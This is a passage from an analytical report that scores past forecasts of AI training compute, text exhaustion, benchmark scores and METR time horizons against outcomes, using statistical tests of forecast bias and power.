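All these analyses chose their curves, dates or loss functions after seeing at least part of the record. In a stronger test, competing forecasters would publish complete forecasts now and score them later. Each forecast would include the coefficients of its curve and an interval for the outcome on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter. The forecasters would agree on which version of the series to use, what to do if METR replaces it, and a loss function, preferably computed on logs. They would also specify how large a difference in growth counts as an acceleration, and include a slowdown among the possible results.

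The curves must also differ enough on the test date to be distinguishable. The seven-month exponential and the simple S-curve agreed in February 2026, but their forecasts for a year later differ by about one and a half doublings. Forecasters can calculate these gaps in advance and choose test dates when the curves are several standard errors apart.

Even a well-designed test may take a long time to detect a change in the pace of progress. Suppose time horizons doubled every seven months for five years, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a change to doubling every 4.3 months, or 1.08 more doublings a year. If shocks are permanent and the typical yearly shock is 0.41 doublings, this takes about a year and a half of new data. If the typical shock is 1.0 doublings, as the record of other fast-improving technologies suggests, no amount of new data would be enough, because five years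 of earlier data leave the original growth rate too uncertain.

These figures are for a single test on a date set in advance. If the tester checks the results four times and stops at the first significant one, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by four. This raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.50 standard errors and lengthens the wait with the smaller shocks from a year and a half to almost two and a half years.

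## How forecasts of training compute and data have fared

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. OpenAI based the trend on 15 systems, chosen because they were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of 2 or 3. Others soon extended the trend into a forecast.

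OpenAI's post described the past and gave no growth rate, date or interval for the future. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but added that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, noted that people commonly took the trend as evidence that extremely capable systems would come sooner than expected, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had used it to argue that near-term artificial general intelligence was plausible. Others expected a slowdown. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

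Growth in training compute did slow, and sooner than budget limits required. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have taken a run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million. The post added new points to OpenAI's graph but included no formal test.

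### Testing the 2018 trend

A doubling every 3.4 months gives 60/3.4 = 17.6 doublings in five years. If compute had doubled every six months, which is fourfold growth per year, it would have doubled 10 times. The forecast error would then be −7.6 doublings, meaning the forecast was too high by a factor of about 200.

For a random walk with drift, a slope estimated from six years of data and extended for five has a forecast standard error of

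$$K\sqrt{5+\frac{5^2}{6}} = 3.03\,K,$$

where $K$ is the typical yearly shock. Whether the miss is surprising depends almost entirely on $K$. The table uses normal cut-offs, as if $K$ were known.

| Yearly shock $K$, in doublings | Where it comes from | 95% margin, as a factor either way | Miss, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | The invented series used earlier | 5 | −6.2 |
| 1.0 | Other fast-improving technologies, fitted in logs | 61 | −2.5 |
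| 1.8 | The same technologies, fitted with a straight line | 1,600 | −1.4 |
| 4 | Five of OpenAI's own systems | 14 million | −0.6 |

The last row comes from AlexNet (September 2012), the image model VGG (September 2014), the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2 (December 2015), Google's translation system (September 2016) and AlphaGo Zero (October 2017). By OpenAI's figures, the training compute of the last four was 4.2, 5.8, 13.8 and 18.2 doublings above AlexNet's. Compute rose by eight doublings in the nine months before the translation system, when steady growth would have added 2.7. With this jump, the earlier formula for irregular dates gives yearly shocks of about 4 doublings. Some of that is measurement error, because OpenAI had to guess how much data the translation system used, but replacing it with another 2016 system on the list still gives about 3.

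The extrapolation fails a 5% test if yearly shocks were smaller than about 1.3 doublings. If the shocks were as large as OpenAI's own data suggest, it passes, but only because six years of such a volatile series are almost no help in predicting the next five.

The actual miss was larger than in this example. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4×10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's figures, and GPT-4, released 65 months later, used about 2×10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 7.2 doublings, while the trend implied 19.1, so the error is −12 doublings, or a factor of 4,000. AlphaGo Zero used an unusual amount of compute, but starting from the translation system instead gives nearly the same error (−11.4 doublings). A secret run cannot explain the gap either, because GPT-4 cost tens of millions of dollars and a run 4,000 times as large would have cost more than $100 billion.

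### Epoch AI's growth estimates

Epoch AI has estimated the growth of training compute several times, most fully in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it is highly cited, sets a record on a well-known benchmark, is historically important or has many users.

| Published | Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
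| 2022 | Notable | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4-fold | 3.8 to 5.3 (95%) |
| 2022 | Unusually large for their time | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3-fold | 1.6 to 3.0 (95%) |
| 2024 | Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 (90%) |
| 2024 | Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 (90%) |
| 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 (90%) |
| 2024 | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 (90%) |
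| 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 (90%) |
| 2026 | Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 4 to 6 (90%) |

The last row is the newest figure, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

Estimates of growth in frontier training compute depend on how the frontier is defined as well as on the data. In 2022 Epoch AI counted models that were unusually large compared with others of the same period, and in 2024 it switched to the ten largest. With the same data up to May 2024, the old definition gives 3.7-fold growth a year and the new one 5.3-fold. Over five years the two rates differ by a factor of six, so a tester has to score a forecast using the definition it was based on.

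The fourth row comes closest to a test on new data. The training compute of notable models grew 4.4-fold a year both up to 2022 and afterwards. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held, which is fair, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The interval from 1.5 to 11.8 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings a year, so the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if growth had risen to about 25-fold a year or compute had begun to shrink. The interval also comes from resampling the models, so it doesn't account for permanent shocks.

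Epoch AI formally tested for a change in growth among the ten largest models. A line that bends in January 2018 fitted far better than a single exponential, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷ even without the AlphaGo systems. The test treats each model's deviation from the line as independent and does not correct for having searched for the date of the bend. Growth was 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020 and 4.2-fold a year from 2018, a fall of about 0.7 doublings a year. If shocks are permanent, with roughly eight years before the change and six after it, the standard error of that fall is $0.54K$, where $K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks in doublings. The slowdown is then significant only if $K$ is below about 0.7, or below 0.45 after correcting for the search. Epoch AI warned that the date and size of the slowdown were not robust.

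### Hindcasts from GPT-3

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates, extrapolated from GPT-3, could have predicted the training compute of the largest models of 2023. GPT-3 used 3×10²³ FLOP in May 2020. The table gives the errors in doublings, recalculated from exact release dates and extended to Grok 4.

| Growth rate | Estimated from data up to | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
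|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (notable models) | June 2020 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| 4-fold | May 2024 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 5-fold | May 2024 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 6.9-fold (ten largest models) | June 2020 | −1.7 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

The rates in the middle two rows come from data that include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so their apparent accuracy is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A forecaster in 2020 would have had only the rates in the first and last rows, whose forecasts for Grok 4 differ by a factor of about 50. Epoch AI called that wider range reasonably consistent with the outcomes but did not test it formally. The miss on Grok 4 would justify rejecting the 6.9-fold rate only if $K$ were below about 0.66. The three errors in each row also share a starting point, a slope and most of their shocks, so together they provide little more evidence than one observation.

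One forecast of training compute was made in advance and can be scored. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended fourfold to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for the near future. The largest model it knew of was Gemini Ultra, at 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Nineteen months after Gemini Ultra, Grok 4 used ten times as much compute, while the baseline had implied 9 to 13 times. The result was therefore between 0.1 doublings above the forecast and 0.4 doublings below it.

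A year later the same forecast looks too high. With Grok 4 still the largest known run, the error is between −1.8 and −2.7 doublings. But missing compute figures can only make the known record too low, so an outcome below a compute forecast may only mean that a larger run went unrecorded. An outcome above the forecast is good evidence that the forecast was too low.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, so the compute these companies pay for is growing roughly 4.5-fold to 6-fold a year. That is consistent with fivefold annual growth in training compute, but the check is indirect because the spending also covers running the models for customers.

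### Forecasts of a slowdown

OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the break to a change in method. Developers had found that more post-training, the stage after a model learns from a large body of text, could give the same performance with about a tenth of the earlier compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have given 56 times. A fivefold trend would therefore have been too high by at least four doublings for the best models, but it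 was off by less than one doubling for the largest models.

Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably exceed GPT-4.5 in training compute, but this forecast has not been scored. Epoch AI staff were testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, but without published compute figures, a scorer would have to compare two outside estimates. Even a clear answer would be weak evidence of the forecast's quality, because Epoch AI said only "probably".

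Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029, because runs of more than about nine months would not make economic sense. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If nothing replaces that contribution, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 2.9-fold, a drop of 0.8 doublings a year. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about two years if yearly shocks are 0.41 doublings and about 13 years if they are 1.0.

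Epoch AI also projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first was Grok 3, in February 2025. The projection counts only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and none of the closed 2026 models in Costa's audit had a compute estimate, so a count well below 30 could mean slower growth or less disclosure.

### The tournament question

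In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median answer was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

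The failure of the 2018 trend influenced these answers. One team noted that the trend would have required a training run costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, and concluded that costs had flattened. Another wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. A third argued that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had released earlier in 2022.

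Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the 38 questions resolved so far but gives no outcome for this one, though it can be estimated. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the cost of the most expensive run at about ten times GPT-4's, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4's at around $500 million. GPT-4 therefore cost about $50 million. That was already 0.5 doublings above the superforecasters' median 21 months before the question's date, though 0.3 doublings below the experts' median.

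If GPT-4.5 counts, the errors would be much larger, at +2.5 and +1.7, based on Epoch AI's rough cost of $200 million for its pre-training. The model came out in February 2025, so much of the spending probably fell in 2024. The experts' forecasts were therefore far too low if the question covers money spent, but slightly too high if it covers models released.

The forecasters' expectations for later years look worse. Their answers for 2024 and 2050 implied spending growth of 6% to 11% a year among superforecasters and 6% to 20% among experts. At 20% a year, a $60 million run in 2024 becomes about $180 million in 2030, but Grok 4 cost nearly three times that in 2025. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year.

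The institute compared forecasters with simple methods across all the resolved questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat an extrapolation of the current trend. A test of the compute question alone could show little. With two independent errors, the t-test's cut-off is 12.7, so their average must be more than six times the gap between them for a significant result. The 2018 extrapolation missed by −12 doublings and the superforecasters by between +0.5 and +2.5, and errors in opposite directions are no evidence that compute forecasts share a bias.

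### When the text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the first prominent forecast of when developers will run out of text. They projected demand in two ways, by extending the past growth of training datasets and by calculating how much text would make the best use of projected compute. They then compared demand with the estimated stock of text. They estimated that there were about nine trillion words, or roughly 12 trillion tokens, of high-quality text such as books, news and scientific papers. They projected that developers would run out of it around 2024, and very likely before 2026, and would run out of low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

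The 2024 revision moved the projected date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. It put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or about 25 times the earlier estimate of the high-quality stock. Most of the change comes from findings that carefully filtered web pages can train models about as well as curated text and that models can learn from the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues replaced the first projection without formally testing it.

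The 2022 projection was about right by its own numbers. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire estimated stock of high-quality text. But Meta drew heavily on filtered web text, much of which would have counted as low-quality in the 2022 analysis. Datasets also kept growing, and Alibaba trained Qwen3, released a year later, on about 36 trillion tokens. The projection can therefore be scored as right about the date but wrong about its more important claim, that high-quality text would soon limit training.

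The revised projection is harder still to score. If the largest dataset has $D_0$ tokens at time $t_0$ and doubles $g$ times a year, it reaches a stock of $S$ tokens at

$$T = t_0 + \frac{\log_2(S/D_0)}{g}.$$

If training datasets double in size once a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, a stock of 100 trillion tokens runs out in autumn 2026, 300 trillion in spring 2028, and 1,000 trillion in early 2030. Uncertainty about the stock alone covers more than half of the forecast interval, and it will persist because nobody will observe the stock directly. With two doublings a year, 300 trillion tokens would run out in late 2026.

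The projection also depends on past trends continuing. If text becomes scarce, developers have good reason to use less of it, so datasets may level off before the stock runs out. The shift to post-training in 2025 also reduced the need for text. Epoch AI listed a shortage of high-quality text among the possible limits on larger training runs, and noted that a large model can write training data for a smaller one, which makes it unclear what counts as using up human text.

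By December 2026, the first year of the interval is almost over. Outsiders cannot tell how close developers are to the limit without published dataset sizes, and if developers have not yet exhausted the stock of data, the interval can be proved wrong only after 2032. A forecaster who wants a result sooner could predict the size in tokens of the largest published training dataset at the end of each year, with an interval. The error would be measured in doublings, as it is for compute, and would not depend on anyone's estimate of the stock.

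## How forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons have fared

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high, and a few missed by a huge margin. It is harder to say whether the forecasts are biased, because they were made on only a handful of dates and a few results that surprised many forecasters account for much of the error.

### Contests and tournaments from 2019 to 2022

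In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in the middle of each of the next four years. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, nearly the score they had expected three years later.

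| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error in points | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
| Something-Something V2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The four errors average +0.58 logits, mostly because of MATH. The standard error is 0.47, so the t-statistic is 1.2, below the cut-off of 3.18 for statistical significance. The MATH forecast was clearly bad, but the four errors together don't show that these forecasters were biased about benchmarks in general.

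A year later, Steinhardt scored the forecasts for June 2023 and added some that people had made in mid-2022, after seeing Minerva's result. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, were well calibrated. The original Hypermind forecasters did worst and again underestimated progress on MMLU. This error partly repeated their first one, because they had made their 2023 forecasts in 2021, before the unexpected progress of 2022.

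Metaculus had also run a much larger set of questions, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, Prieto recorded the percentile at which the outcome fell in the crowd's final distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A standard test did not reject an even spread.

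The pooled result combines errors in opposite directions. Benchmark progress was faster than forecast, while growth in computing power and the number of new papers was slower. Benchmarks differed from each of the other categories with a p-value below 1%, but that calculation assumes the questions were independent, and many of them depended on the same few months of research. Prieto also doubted that all the questions measured AI progress, because some of the compute questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

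When the crowd expected too much, it was often overconfident, with the outcome more likely to land below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions, on a scale where higher is better and zero is chance. A July 2021 analysis of 64 earlier AI questions on the site found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

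The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included the training-cost question described earlier, also asked about benchmarks. Participants made their forecasts between June and October that year, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The last row of outcomes is about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

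| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Combined p-value, if the four are independent | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Combined p-value, if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The combined p-values treat each percentage as the chance of a result at least that good. Each one converts to a normal score $z_i$, the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with that probability. For $q$ outcomes with correlation $r$ between them, the test statistic is

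$$Z = \frac{\sum z_i}{\sqrt{q+q(q-1)\,r}}.$$

For the superforecasters, the scores sum to 5.6, which gives $Z=2.8$ with $r=0$ and 1.8 with $r=0.5$. The value of 0.5 is only a guess, but some correlation is certain, because better mathematical reasoning raised performance on at least two of the four. The evidence is therefore suggestive against the superforecasters' distributions and weak against the experts'.

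The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. Over all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat an extrapolated trend.

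### The 2025 survey and a sign test

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress in AI.

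| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

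RE-Bench scores can't be converted to logits because they aren't percentages. A score of 0 matches the starting code, a score of 1 matches a human expert, and a model that does better than the expert scores above 1.

Four of the five outcomes were above the forecast. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of four or more positive errors out of five is

$$\frac{5+1}{32} = 0.1875,$$

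and the two-sided p-value is 0.375. With only five errors, as noted earlier, the sign test could not have reached the 5% level anyway.

The five errors aren't independent either, because the same few models set the records on all the benchmarks. If the errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, every number of positive errors from 0 to 5 has probability one sixth. A split at least as lopsided as four to one then has probability 0.67, so the p-value rises from 0.375 to 0.67.

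Two of the four positive signs are also close to ties. The FrontierMath outcome was 0.7 percentage points above the forecast, or about two problems on a benchmark of roughly 300. The RE-Bench outcome was 0.03 above its forecast, and it came from running only Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thought newer models might have scored higher. The OSWorld figure rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis came out, which doubled the forecast error in percentage points but didn't change its sign.

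The average of the four logit errors is +0.27, with a standard error of 0.34, so the survey shows no sign of a general bias. By most standards the forecasts were good. The FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% in a year, and the median forecast was within one percentage point of the result. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. People who answered late therefore had a much easier task than the starting scores in the table suggest, while some who answered early reasoned from the old scores.

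Respondents gave reasons for misses in both directions. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because high scores would suggest their models were dangerous. Many expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise rapidly to about 90%, because companies compete on that benchmark and scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale.

Respondents also erred in both directions on the survey's other questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion, an error of +0.9 doublings. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only 0.625% did, an error of −1.7 doublings. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the 2025 benchmark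 forecasts as about right.

### The seven-month trend as a forecast

In March 2025, METR published an estimate that time horizons were doubling every seven months. A forecast that extended this trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model measured at the time, would have been too low for every later record. The table uses METR's January 2026 task suite, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 60 minutes.

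| Model | Release | Forecast | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 minutes | 121 minutes | +0.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 minutes | 214 minutes | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 minutes | 320 minutes | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 185 minutes | 720 minutes | +2.0 |

The four positive errors are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because they all start from the same value and each includes the errors before it. The changes between successive models do not overlap. Relative to the seven-month trend, they are +0.77, +0.29, +0.07 and +0.83 doublings, over gaps of 51 to 113 days.

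Time horizons grew by 3.8 doublings a year over this period, against 1.7 on the seven-month trend, an excess of 2.1. Yearly volatility, estimated with the earlier formula for irregular dates, is about 1.14 doublings, including measurement noise. The standard error of the excess is then $1.14/\sqrt{0.95}\approx 1.17$. The t-statistic is about 1.8, below the cut-off of 3.18 for three degrees of freedom, so by this test a year of fast growth is not enough to reject the seven-month trend.

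The test is cautious because it treats measurement noise as permanent shocks and has very little power with only four changes. Other evidence favours a faster rate, including Epoch AI's comparisons of growth before and after reasoning models and METR's own estimate that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. But forecasts based on the faster rates were also below METR's measurement for Opus 4.6, the first model that could test them. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days gave 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for February 2026, and METR measured 12 hours. All three forecasts are inside METR's interval, so the measurement does not rule out any of them.

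### People forecasting time horizons

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions on 14 January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than that trend, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

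METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. The new median guess, in the version that Planned Obsolescence (2026) shared with the Effective Altruism Forum, was more than 100 hours if anyone could measure it. The January forecast, made seven weeks earlier, gave a time horizon above 100 hours a probability of about 1% if its distribution was lognormal.

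Cotra made this revision in response to one noisy measurement, but also cited agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The January forecast was still unresolved in early December, and METR's older task suite cannot be used to resolve it because its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold were also close to the trend. In a saved copy of Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, prices implied a median of about 20 hours. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) opened when GPT-5 held the record at 2 hours 17 minutes. In a saved copy, traders gave a 44% chance to a record below eight hours, which is roughly where a seven-month doubling time leads, and 32% to 12 hours or more. A record of 12 hours or more is not evidence of a bad forecast, because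 traders gave it about a one-in-three chance.

The often-quoted superforecasters' estimate of May 2026 comes from the eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design, in which computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public answer surveys every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the forecasts for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours.

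| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The forecasts from experts and superforecasters thus almost exactly continued the trend from March 2025, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. A doubling time of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the measured time horizon had nearly reached the level forecast for eight months ahead.

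The longer-range forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. Going from a time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes 1.2 doublings in three to four years, or one doubling every two and a half years or more. The experts may have expected this for reasons such as limits on compute. A tester can score the 2026 and 2030 forecasts separately. If the time horizon passes eight hours in 2027, the experts' main mistake will have been to expect a slowdown.

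Progress fell short of some forecasters' expectations at first and exceeded them later. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by then. The record was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings lower. Eight hours had been a fast case and not a median, so the gap doesn't count as a forecasting error, but it shows that the surprise was toward slower progress. In 2026, the same forecaster reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had been significantly above his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 was above them again even after he had updated them.

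### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly graded its AI 2027 scenario by comparing how far a quantity has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move, so a pace of 100% means the prediction is on schedule. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, so the group preferred to average within each category first.

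The ratio of actual to forecast gain depends heavily on the starting value. The authors started from a SWE-bench Verified score of 72% and used 74.5% as the actual score in mid-2025, against the scenario's forecast of 85%, so the actual gain was 19% of the forecast gain. Staley's earlier LessWrong calculation started from 64% and found 52%. The two calculations used mid-2025 scores only half a point apart, but Staley's result was almost three times as large.

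The time-horizon grade varied just as much. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the scenario's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the originally published graph, which contained an error. The right figure for scoring the published forecast is 0.66, because 1.04 is measured against the model that the authors say they meant.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. The reasons were a change in measurement (METR's new task suite), new models that stayed on the faster trend, and a fresh look at the old data.

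In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace of real-world progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. The new calculation left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. The SWE-bench forecast was one of the worst, so dropping it probably accounts for some of the increase. To compare the two estimates, a tester would need to score the same predictions both times.

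By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) thought reality was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on one measure, the acceleration due to AI. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given such an acceleration a probability below 4%. The outcome is itself a rough estimate, as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

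The group's forecasts of when AI will automate AI research moved later during 2025, then earlier in each of the three 2026 updates. Under Nordhaus's test, described earlier, repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster reacts too slowly to news. But three independent revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

### Whether forecasters underestimate AI

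Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the fullest case that forecasters have systematically underestimated AI progress. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

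Todd blamed two mistakes. One was assuming growth about halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. The other was thinking in percentage points, which make gains from a low score look smaller than they do in logits.

Some of the apparent bias can come from how organisers choose questions. They favour benchmarks that look hard, since nearly solved ones make uninteresting questions. Suppose progress on 100 benchmarks varies with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and forecasts of it are unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. If an organiser keeps the ten benchmarks that forecasters consider hardest, progress on those ten will exceed the forecasts by about 0.4 logits on average, because this selection tends to pick benchmarks on which the forecasters were too pessimistic.

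Selecting bold predictions has the reverse effect. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Five of its 11 predictions had come due by September 2026, and four of those had failed because progress was slower than predicted. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The prediction that succeeded was about the IMO gold medal. We can't infer from either sample how forecasts do on average.

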